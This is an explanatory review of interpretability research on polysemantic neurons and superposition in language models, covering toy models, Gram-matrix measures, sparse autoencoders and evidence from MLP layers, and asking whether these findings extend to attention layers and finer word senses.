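# Whether findings about feature mixing in MLP neurons carry over to attention layers and to fine-grained meaning

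## What does it mean for neurons to mix features?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Interpretability researchers try to explain such a network by working out what each of its internal units responds to, then building up an account of the whole. The neuron is the obvious unit to start with, but many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. For example, in the small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues study in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

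Most of what researchers know about feature mixing comes from MLP layers, and much of it from experiments that sort text into broad categories such as mathematics and code. They don't yet know how much of it holds for attention layers or for finer distinctions of meaning.

### The parts of a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every later layer adds another vector to it. The running total at each token position is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information to one another through it.

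Each block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between token positions. It consists of several *attention heads*, which run in parallel and independently add their results to the stream. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give each token up to that point, then brings over a weighted mixture of the information it extracts from those tokens. The query and key weights determine where the head attends, and the value and output weights determine what it moves. A head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands.

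The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix of input weights to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number. The simplest is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry in the resulting list is a *neuron*, and its value is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has an output vector. The layer multiplies each output vector by its neuron's activation and adds the sum of the results to the stream. Many recent models, including the Qwen family, compute each activation as the product of two projections of the stream instead of using one, but they sum the output vectors in the same way.

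An MLP's nonlinearity acts on each number in the hidden layer separately, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron represents. Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a *privileged basis*. By contrast, Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix that touches it without changing the model's behavior, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. Attention layers have no neurons of this kind, which complicates comparisons with MLPs.

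### Features, and how they can share a space

A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. No definition is fully satisfactory, but in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They use the last, while acknowledging that it is slightly circular. In most of the literature, a feature is also a direction in activation space. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activation vector extends in that direction, and when several features are present, their vectors add up. A neuron's axis is one of many directions in this space, and a feature may or may not lie along it.

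Researchers first found polysemantic neurons in image classifiers. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation to Nguyen and colleagues in 2016. It also gives a well-known example from Olah and colleagues in 2017, a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies.

One explanation for why neurons mix features is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions holds at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, so some of the features' directions must overlap. Reading off one feature then picks up traces of others, an unwanted effect called *interference*. The idea predates 2022, when Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely.

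Their toy network receives a list of invented features, squeezes it through a smaller number of dimensions and has to restore the original list. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Some features matter more than others, in the sense that training penalises errors on them more heavily. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on how often the features were absent:

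- When all five were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the rest.
- When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

A version of the network without a ReLU at the output never did this. It kept only the most important features, as many as it had dimensions, no matter how rare the features were.

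*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a still smaller example that shows why rarity matters. Two features, each either on or off, share a single number. The first pushes the number up to +1 and the second pushes it down to −1. A decoder with a ReLU treats a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second, and it is right whenever at most one of them is on. If both are on, they cancel and the decoder misses both. Suppose each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the other. Both are then on once in 400 inputs, which causes two errors, or one error per 200 inputs on average. Reserving the number for the first feature and always guessing that the second is off would cause one error per 20 inputs. Sharing produces fewer errors as long as each feature is on less than half the time. This result depends on the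 nonlinearity, because the best linear decoder recovers only half of the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are.

The number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so in a large space any two features need interfere only slightly. A ReLU with a small negative offset can remove slight interference, though it also weakens the true signal a little. Most possible properties of text are absent from most texts, so serious interference is uncommon.

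Elhage and colleagues were themselves unsure how much of this carries over to trained language models. Their basic experiments used features that occur independently, whereas in real text certain words tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small models to compress records of which words occur in passages of internet text. In these models, features that tend to occur together can take overlapping directions, which helps the model reconstruct each of them, and words with related meanings form clusters. Overlap between two directions is therefore not always a harmful side effect of having too few dimensions.

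### Why a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition

Superposition is a claim about how many features a layer represents and how their directions are arranged. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons will be polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because several other arrangements of features also produce them.

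The simplest way for neurons to mix features is a rotation. Suppose two neurons each respond to one feature, and the feature directions are then turned by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and, as Shi and colleagues stress, turning them back restores the original arrangement with nothing lost. Arithmetic can have a similar effect. A network that has to multiply *x* and *y* can use the identity (*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)² = 4*xy*, with some neurons responding to the sum and others to the difference. These neurons react when either *x* or *y* is varied alone, although the layer holds only two quantities and has ample room for them.

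Features may also not be single directions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some quantities in trained language models vary along curves and that some concepts span several dimensions. A neuron whose axis cuts across such a curve responds to whichever values lie on the neuron's side of the curve. Information may also be encoded only in combinations of neurons. For example, three on/off neurons can label eight memorised items with the binary numbers from 000 to 111, so that each neuron is on for four unrelated items. One could count every combination as a feature, which would make this superposition. Elhage and colleagues similarly acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

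Training can favour mixed neurons even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition, going as far as letting only one neuron fire at a time, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a short calculation. Suppose that every input has exactly one of four equally common features, that each feature predicts a different next token, and that the model has one on/off neuron. If the neuron fires for the first feature alone, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron.

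Features can also come to share a neuron by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. A network starts training with random weights, so some features happen to begin closest to the same neuron. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, about eight such pairs are expected. Either noise or regularisation (extra penalties on a network's weights or activations) can then cause training to strengthen the overlap instead of undoing it.

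A neuron can also appear to mix features when it does not. If it tracks one unfamiliar concept, its activations can look like a jumble to a person who does not know the concept. People can also see a single concept where there is none. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the inputs with the highest activations along a *random* direction look coherent about as often as those for a real neuron. Shi and colleagues conclude that no one has measured the relative shares of these causes in any trained model. They use the word superposition only for features whose directions overlap but which a single decoder can still recover to a stated accuracy. Under this definition, showing that a layer holds more features than dimensions requires a count of such features, which a list of neuron labels does not provide.

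The features of a trained model are unknown, so researchers estimate them, most often with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, usually with many more entries than the layer has neurons. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries at once, so that each entry may correspond to one feature. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 entries and found most of them much easier to interpret than the neurons. However, a good reconstruction does not guarantee that the model itself uses those directions.

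### From MLP neurons to attention, and from tasks to meanings

People who modify or monitor models have practical reasons to care whether two natural inferences from this work are sound. The first is that attention heads mix features in the same way as MLP neurons. The second is that if a model uses largely different neurons for mathematics and code, it also separates finer meanings, such as the bank of a river and the bank that lends money.

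Pruning removes parts of a model to make it smaller and faster. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied models specialised in mathematics or code, scoring each MLP neuron by how much more strongly it fires on the target task than on question answering and dialogue. In a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, deleting the lowest-scoring 10% of neurons lowered accuracy on a set of word problems only from 94.5% to 92.2%. When they deleted the highest-scoring neurons instead, performance collapsed at around 10%. They did not prune attention because earlier studies had found that changes there do more harm.

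In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ranked units in MLP and attention layers by how consistently they contribute on a given kind of text. Their "attention neuron" is one channel of the heads' combined output and has no nonlinearity of its own. In a 4-billion-parameter model, they silenced the top 1% of code-related units in every layer, after excluding units that also score highly on general text. Silencing MLP units raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, by 77% on code and 24% on mathematics. Silencing attention units raised it by only about 6% on each, so the effect was weak and not specific to code. Part of the difference may come from the exclusion step, which Wang and colleagues suspect removes more of the useful signal in attention than in MLPs.

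Broad categories also hide some of what neurons do. The score that Siam and colleagues use records only differences, so a neuron with an activation of 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on dialogue can rank the same as one with 0.1 and 0.4, though the first is far more active on mathematics. They suggest that the loss of such moderately useful neurons adds up, and at 35% pruning the same model's accuracy had fallen to 57.9%. The opposite error is also possible. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that two tasks will appear to share a head or MLP block even if they rely on different features inside it.

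Editing a model's weights to correct a fact or remove a skill can also affect whatever else depends on those weights. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises the possibility that a neuron that seems to mix concepts may be responding to a single word form with several senses, which category labels cannot reveal. Editing a neuron that fires on every "bank" would affect both the river and the financial senses, even in a model whose neurons separate geography from finance quite well on average.

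Monitoring, which Bricken and colleagues list among the uses of a good set of features, requires the same precision. An alarm on a polysemantic neuron goes off when any of its unrelated features is present, and an alarm that covers only MLP layers may miss information that attention heads carry from one token to another. A monitor for dangerous chemistry has to distinguish instructions for making a nerve agent from the safety label on a pesticide, and finding neurons dedicated to chemistry as a whole does little to help with that.

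## How is mixing measured from the weights?

The standard measures of superposition start from a matrix *W* that lists the directions of the features, with one row for each dimension of the layer and one column for each feature. The column *Wᵢ* is the vector that feature *i* contributes to the activations when its value is 1. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, *W* is a weight matrix that the researchers can inspect after training. In a language model nobody knows *W*, which is the main reason mixing is hard to measure.

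### The Gram matrix and two summary numbers

Multiplying *W* by its transpose gives the *Gram matrix*, *WᵀW*. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the dot product of *Wᵢ* and *Wⱼ*. The diagonal entries are squared lengths, close to 1 for a feature that the network represents and close to 0 for one that it drops. The other entries measure overlap. They are zero for directions at right angles, positive for directions that point partly the same way, and negative for directions that point partly opposite ways. The toy network's output is ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*), where *x* is the list of feature values and *b* a list of offsets. If only feature *j* is on, with value 1, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the amount it adds to the readout of feature *i* before the offset and the ReLU.

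Rotating the whole space leaves the Gram matrix *WᵀW* unchanged, so it does not detect harmless mixing, where perpendicular features are only rotated away from the neurons' axes. Shi and colleagues point out that the Gram matrix is also limited because a later layer can read a feature along a direction other than the feature's own. If these readout directions form a second matrix *V*, the layer's interference depends on *VᵀW*, and a good choice of *V* can reduce the error while *WᵀW* stays the same.

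Two numbers summarise *W*. The first is *features per dimension*, ‖*W*‖²_F / *m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions and ‖*W*‖²_F is the sum of the squares of all the entries of *W*. That sum equals the sum of the squared column lengths, so each represented feature adds about 1 to it. The second is the *dimensionality* of a single feature:

*Dᵢ* = ‖*Wᵢ*‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵᵢ* · *Wⱼ*)²

Here *Ŵᵢ* is *Wᵢ* scaled to length one. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature *i*. The denominator adds up the squared projections of all features, including *i* itself, onto the direction of *i*. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and a feature that shares its line with one exact opposite has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Shi and colleagues show that dimensionality equals the "capacity" that Scherlis and colleagues defined in 2022, and that its values add up to at most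 *m*.

A simple example has three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each pair has a dot product of −1/2, so each row of the Gram matrix contains one 1 and two entries of −1/2. Each feature's dimensionality is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The three dimensionalities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and there are 1.5 features per dimension. If one feature is on with value 1, the readouts before the ReLU are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU removes the two errors. If two features are on with value 1, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so after the ReLU the right pair is on at half strength. If all three are on equally, the vectors cancel, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with nothing on.

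*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same arrangement with colours, assigning red, green and blue to the three directions. A dark red with values of 1/3, 0 and 0 then falls on the same point as a salmon with values of 1, 2/3 and 2/3. If at most two primaries may be present at once, every point corresponds to a single colour, but this excludes salmon and white.

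Neither summary number shows whether the features are recoverable. Compare three ways of placing three features, all with non-negative values, in a plane:

| Directions, all of length one | Features per dimension | Dimensionalities | Result when one feature is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120° apart | 1.5 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | A ReLU readout recovers all three |
| Two opposite, one perpendicular | 1.5 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | A ReLU readout recovers all three |
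| Two identical, one perpendicular | 1.5 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | No readout can separate the identical two |

The opposite pair and the identical pair get the same scores because dimensionality squares each overlap, which discards its sign. The full Gram matrix distinguishes them, with an entry of −1 for the opposite pair and +1 for the identical pair.

Shi and colleagues therefore propose a stricter count called the *packing degree*, which is the number of overlapping features that a stated type of decoder can recover to a stated accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. In the earlier example, where two rare features push a single number in opposite directions, there are 2 features per dimension whichever decoder is used. The packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder but 0 with a linear one, unless the accuracy requirement allows losing half the variance.

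Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the Welch–Rankin bound, a classical result that the largest overlap among *n* unit vectors in *m* dimensions is at least √((*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1))). For the three vectors in the plane, this gives 1/2, which they attain exactly. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, it gives only about 0.04, but each feature shares the space with thousands of others, so its dimensionality is just 1/8 even if the directions are spread as evenly as possible. Whether a network can tolerate this much sharing depends on how many features are on at once. For on/off features read through *Wᵀ*, an offset and a ReLU, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a well-spread set of directions allows exact recovery of every combination of up to roughly √*m* active features. For random combinations, the limit rises to roughly *m* / log *n*.

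### Why a weight matrix is not enough

The weights of a trained MLP layer describe neurons rather than features, so the Gram matrix of the neurons' output vectors measures how neurons overlap in the residual stream, not how features overlap. In a layer with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, the output vectors must overlap even if every neuron represents exactly one feature. Features can also share dimensions when the output vectors don't overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons with perpendicular output vectors, and one feature activates the first neuron, another activates the second, and a third activates both equally. Three features then share two dimensions, but a researcher can only detect this by knowing which patterns of activation count as features.

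Even when two feature directions are known, the connection between them computed from the weights can include *interference weights*, which are unwanted contributions from other features. Some researchers avoid feature directions and split the weight matrices into simple parts, a method called parameter decomposition. Most others either choose the features in advance or estimate them.

Elhage and colleagues chose the features in advance. In one experiment they gave a toy network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, then varied how rare the features were. Over wide ranges of rarity, the number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1 or 1/2, that is, one or two features per dimension. The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, the values for tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons. The average can hide this structure. For example,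 five features in three dimensions average 3/5 each, but they could form a triangle, with a dimensionality of 2/3 per feature, and a separate opposite pair, with 1/2 per feature. Elhage and colleagues think at least part of this regularity is probably peculiar to the toy model.

Another of their experiments shows how much the measured mixing depends on which features are included. They trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features, where the features in a set always occurred together. The network placed the features within each set almost at right angles, and the overlaps were between the sets. A researcher who knew only one of the sets would compute a nearly diagonal Gram matrix and conclude that the layer had almost no superposition.

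Toy networks allow exact measurement of mixing, assuming the invented features resemble those of real data in rarity, importance and co-occurrence. They cannot be used to find out which features a language model represents.

### Reading codes from the signs of weights

If we know a layer's inputs, we can use its weights to work out what it computes. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) do this in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* for small networks that learn logical formulas. In their theory, *feature channel coding*, a network computes each feature on a particular set of neurons, called the feature's code. For example, to detect that two on/off inputs, *x₃* and *x₆*, are both on, each neuron in the code can compute ReLU(*x₃* + *x₆* − 1), which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. Codes can overlap as long as they do not share too many neurons, because a false signal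 on one or two neurons is weak compared with a true signal on the whole code.

A network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output was trained to detect whether both inputs were on in at least one of eight fixed pairs. Its raw weight matrix looked like noise. The columns of paired inputs were then placed side by side, and only the rows for neurons with positive output weights were kept. Each remaining row had nearly identical weights for the two inputs in a pair. Inputs 3 and 11, which form a pair, had positive weights on the same six neurons, while inputs 3 and 4, from different pairs, shared only two. The neurons with negative output weights had weights of opposite sign for the two inputs in a pair, so they fired when one was on without the other and pushed the output towards "no".

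Adler and colleagues could recover the formula without knowing it in advance. They took the absolute values of the first layer's weights and matched each column with the column it correlated with most. When the network had enough training data to perform well, this almost always found all the pairs.

The neurons were polysemantic, and one belonged to the codes for four different pairs. But the network had twice as many neurons as pairs, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the sharing. Adler and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that overlapping codes greatly outnumber separate ones, which would make training more likely to arrive at an overlapping code.

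In larger tests, Adler and colleagues also compared the codes with chance, using networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, and formulas made of four-input clauses. For each clause, they counted the neurons with a positive output weight and positive weights on all four inputs, then made the same count in random matrices with the same proportion of positive weights. With few clauses, the trained networks had far more such neurons than the random matrices. This could not continue as clauses were added, because the number of positive weights is limited. In a network with 32 hidden neurons, about 16 have positive output weights, and each of those has about 16 positive input weights, or 256 in all. A neuron uses four of these weights to code a clause, so there is room for about 64 codings, or two per clause if the formula has 32 clauses. The networks started to make errors at about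 that point. They therefore did not learn many more clauses than they had neurons, although Adler and colleagues report that networks trained on shorter clauses can handle a much larger number.

The method requires no activations or second network, but it does require known inputs. When Adler and colleagues scrambled the inputs with an embedding matrix, the codes were visible in the weights only after multiplication by that same matrix. In a language model, the inputs to all but the earliest layers are features that the model has computed, in unknown directions. Adler and colleagues outline a procedure that would decode one layer at a time, using each result to decode the next, but they leave the central step, inferring the features that a layer passes on, to future work. Sorting weights by sign also discards their sizes, which could matter more in tasks that are less like logic.

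### Estimating directions with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually estimate *W* in a real model with a sparse autoencoder. They can put the directions of its dictionary entries into a matrix and compute the Gram matrix as if those directions were the true features. This assumes that features are single directions, that few of them are active at once, and that the dictionary has found the right ones. The number of features per dimension is then almost meaningless, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary. For a layer of 512 neurons, a dictionary of 4,096 entries of length one gives a value of 8 whatever the layer represents.

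Tests on artificial data, where the true directions are known, show that a dictionary can explain most of the variance in activations while missing nearly all of the true directions. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, generated activations from them and trained dictionaries with 3,200 entries. When all features were equally common, two popular types of dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while another type recovered 99.9% of them. When a few features were much more common than the rest, the two popular types explained 71% of the variance and found 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. A good reconstruction therefore does not establish that the overlaps between dictionary entries match those between the model's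 features.

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its entries are interpretable, and they automate this judgement. One language model writes a description of an entry based on the texts where the entry is most active. A model then uses only that description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones on which the entry is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how informative a high score is by training dictionaries on models with random weights.

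In one study, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at several depths in Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before training. In the other two, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as each trained matrix, either everywhere or everywhere except in the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They scored 100 entries from each autoencoder's dictionary. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at all depths. The gap was wider in small models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the scores separate trained from random one-layer networks.

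In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token in the trained model a fresh random vector every time it occurred, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation. Scores dropped almost to chance. The scores therefore depend on consistent token identity, which survives a pass through random weights. An entry that fires on a single word is easy to describe, whether or not the model has learned anything about the word. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each entry's activity is spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in the random models. They suggest that text may already contain superposed structure that a random network preserves, or that a random network may create or amplify such structure, but they leave open which is true.

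Korznikov and colleagues ran a related control that randomized the dictionary instead of the model. They left the trained language model unchanged, froze the dictionary's directions at their random starting values, and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. These dictionaries scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

More demanding tests do reveal a difference. Shi and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on transformers trained on chess game records, where the true state of the board is known. Dictionaries from the trained network scored 0.48 on a measure of how well single entries identify properties of the board, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries from a random network. In a test on GPT-2 small, researchers tried to change the model's answer predictably by editing a few dictionary entries, and a dictionary with frozen random directions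 did markedly worse than trained ones. An estimate of feature overlap is therefore more credible if the dictionary entries have passed either kind of test. Readable descriptions alone add little to its credibility, and it is hard to say how much without a random-network baseline.

### Measuring the sensitivity of outputs

Researchers can also measure overlap without naming any features inside the network. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how a network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. For an input *x*, the matrix *J* contains the derivative of each output with respect to each input coordinate. Averaging *JᵀJ* over many inputs gives a matrix *G*. An off-diagonal entry of *G* is large when changing one input coordinate affects the outputs in much the same way as changing another. The paper's measure, *F*, is the square root of the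 sum of the squared entries of *G*.

In the toy network, *G* follows from the feature directions. The derivative matrix is *WᵀW* with the rows for outputs that the ReLU switches off set to zero. Averaging over inputs gives *G* = *WᵀW* · *P* · *WᵀW*, where *P* is a diagonal matrix of how often each output is on. Overlap between features raises *F*, but so does a stronger response. *F* is about 3.18 for the three directions at 120 degrees with every output on, and about 1.73 for three features that each have their own dimension and so do not overlap. Multiplying the second network's outputs by about 1.36 also raises its *F* to about 3.18. Sun and colleagues normalise their language models' outputs to limit this effect, and they describe *F* as a property of the function a network computes, not as a count of meaningful features.

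They trained 254 transformers at twelve fixed sizes of up to 50 million parameters, varying depth and width at each size. At each size from 10 million parameters upwards, the shapes with lower prediction error also had lower *F*, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative. These results connect *F* to prediction error but do not test whether a network with lower *F* has less superposition. In their toy experiments, a predictor that always returns the average of the training data has an *F* of zero because its output never changes. With the largest training set, it had a slightly lower error than the network. Low sensitivity can therefore mean that a model has learned nothing about its input.

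*F* also depends on the choice of scale, since stretching the input coordinates changes it, although rotating them does not. Because tokens are discrete, Sun and colleagues have to treat them as points in a continuous space before they can take derivatives. *F* covers the whole path from input to output, so it cannot isolate the overlap in a particular layer. This makes it unsuitable for comparing MLP layers with attention layers.

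### Where the measures disagree

The survey by Shi and colleagues contains several cases in which reasonable measures conflict. One concerns scores for how well a dictionary separates features. Chanin (2026) tested such scores on artificial data with 16,384 known directions. He built an ideal dictionary from 4,096 of the true directions and gave it the exact value of each feature on every input. A widely used score of this type ranked 11 of 35 trained dictionaries above the ideal one, so it cannot serve as evidence about how features overlap.

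The other case concerns the number of features in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis (2025) estimated features per dimension from the lengths of the weight vectors and found that it fell under this training. Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated an effective number of features from how evenly activity is distributed over the entries of a sparse autoencoder. By this measure, a hundred entries count as a hundred features if they are equally active, but as little more than one if a single entry dominates. Their estimate could rise as networks became more robust, particularly on simple tasks with ample capacity, and it fell on complex tasks or when capacity was short. The two groups studied different networks, so their results need not contradict each other. But a rise in Bereska and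 colleagues' estimate could also come from the same features being active more evenly, or from the autoencoder dividing one feature among several entries, and neither would change the lengths of the weight vectors.

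## What has been found in MLP layers?

The evidence on MLP layers comes from toy networks, full language models and one-layer language models. The one-layer models are trained on real text, but because they have only one MLP layer, they cannot build features from an earlier MLP's output.

### Neurons that work in combination

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven full language models from the Pythia family for more than 100 features, including the language of a text, parts of speech and facts about people. Their method, *sparse probing*, trains a simple classifier on the activations of at most *k* neurons in one layer to predict whether a feature is present. If one neuron is enough for an accurate prediction, that neuron may be dedicated to the feature. If accuracy rises steeply as *k* grows, the information is probably spread over several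 neurons.

Some of the features were pairs of words that mean something different together, such as "social security" and "prime factors". A model receives the two words as separate tokens, so it has to detect the combination. For each of 21 pairs, Gurnee and colleagues compared the pair with texts where either word appeared without the other. They found many neurons that each distinguished the two cases almost perfectly. But on a wider sample of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

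A few such neurons together can still identify one phrase. Three neurons in the same layer all fire on "social security", though each may fire more strongly on something else. Because their other triggers differ, the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the sample. Gurnee and colleagues believe this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. Word pairs are well suited to superposition because only one pair can end at a given token, so two of these features are never active at once.

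Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. In an idealised network that packs many word pairs into a few dimensions, each neuron needs large input weights and a large negative offset, which keeps it off when the input only partly matches. Neurons in the early layers of the Pythia models fit this pattern much better than neurons in later layers. They suggest that the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. This evidence is indirect, since a neuron could have such weights for another reason.

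The study found neurons in the middle layers that seem to follow a single broad property of the text, such as being in French. One fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting one of these neurons to zero made the model worse at predicting the matching type of text and barely affected its predictions on other text. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, zeroing one neuron raised the loss (the average prediction error) on French by 8%. In the largest, with about 524,000, it raised the loss by only 0.2%.

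A neuron can do well on a probe for one feature and still respond to others. One neuron identified research paper titles with an F1 score above 0.95, but those titles accounted for less than half of its activations. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1. The neuron also fired on section titles, which are too rare in a random sample of text to affect the score.

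Needing several neurons to recognise something does not prove that a model uses superposition either. The model could recognise living female footballers by combining separate neurons for being alive, being female and football, each with a single meaning. The compound-word result is stronger evidence of superposition because Gurnee and colleagues checked the neurons on other text and found that they also responded to unrelated things.

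### Directions that are clearer than neurons

Sparse probing can only find features that a researcher has thought of. Bricken and colleagues avoided this limitation by using a sparse autoencoder to find directions in the 512-neuron MLP of their one-layer model. One of the autoencoder's 4,096 dictionary entries responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Subtracting the entry's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

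No single neuron responds to Arabic the way this entry does. The neuron whose activity best matches the entry's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is a small part of what activates it. The entry's direction combines many neurons, 27 of which have coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model from a different random start, and the autoencoder found an entry there whose activity on the same text had a correlation of 0.91 with the first entry's.

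To see whether such cases were typical, one of the researchers scored 162 neurons and dictionary entries without knowing which were which. The sample left out 460 entries that never or hardly ever fired. A score of 0 meant that he could not form any hypothesis about the unit, and a score above 8 meant that it was quite easy to interpret. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for dictionary entries.

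Bricken and colleagues also replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP normally provides, or 94.5% with a dictionary of 131,072 entries. Like other reconstruction scores, these percentages do not measure what share of the layer's features the dictionary has found. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features that each add little.

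A more recent result from full language models suggests that neurons are still useful units despite their poor scores. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced which units affect the output on particular tasks and found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. When a model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state capital, small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate step, and changing their activations changed the answer.

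These findings are compatible with widespread polysemanticity. If a neuron has ten unrelated triggers across all text, sentences that test verb agreement may contain only one of them. The neuron then looks as if it serves only verb agreement, although deleting it would also affect its other roles.

### Connections that no one would design

Superposition also affects the connections between features. Multiplying the weight matrices along the path between two features gives a *virtual weight*, which measures how strongly one directly affects the other. Because all these connections pass through the same limited set of dimensions, training cannot set each virtual weight separately. Some are large only as a side effect of others, and researchers call these *interference weights*.

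Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the effect in toy networks. The simplest, from Elhage and colleagues, has 100 features and 20 dimensions. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, with a weight of 1. The actual connections are the entries of the Gram matrix, and the interference weights are the off-diagonal entries, which connect different features. When Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start, each feature's connection to itself was strongly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

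Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their two language models. The Arabic-script entries in both models raised the probability of Arabic tokens, but their small effects on most other tokens were largely uncorrelated between the models. The researchers suspected that these small effects were interference.

Researchers can't always identify interference weights by their small size. In a more complex toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and intended connections between different features, the intended and unintended weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues consider other ways to separate them, including comparing each weight with its value in an ideal network that has room for every feature, and removing a weight to see whether the loss gets worse. They ask readers to treat the note as preliminary and to place low confidence in its claims.

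Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the second test to a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and 1,024 MLP neurons. To describe the MLP, they trained a *transcoder*, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the layer's output from its input, using a dictionary of 4,096 features. The resulting description had about 331 million virtual weights, one for each connected pair among the tokens, positions and features.

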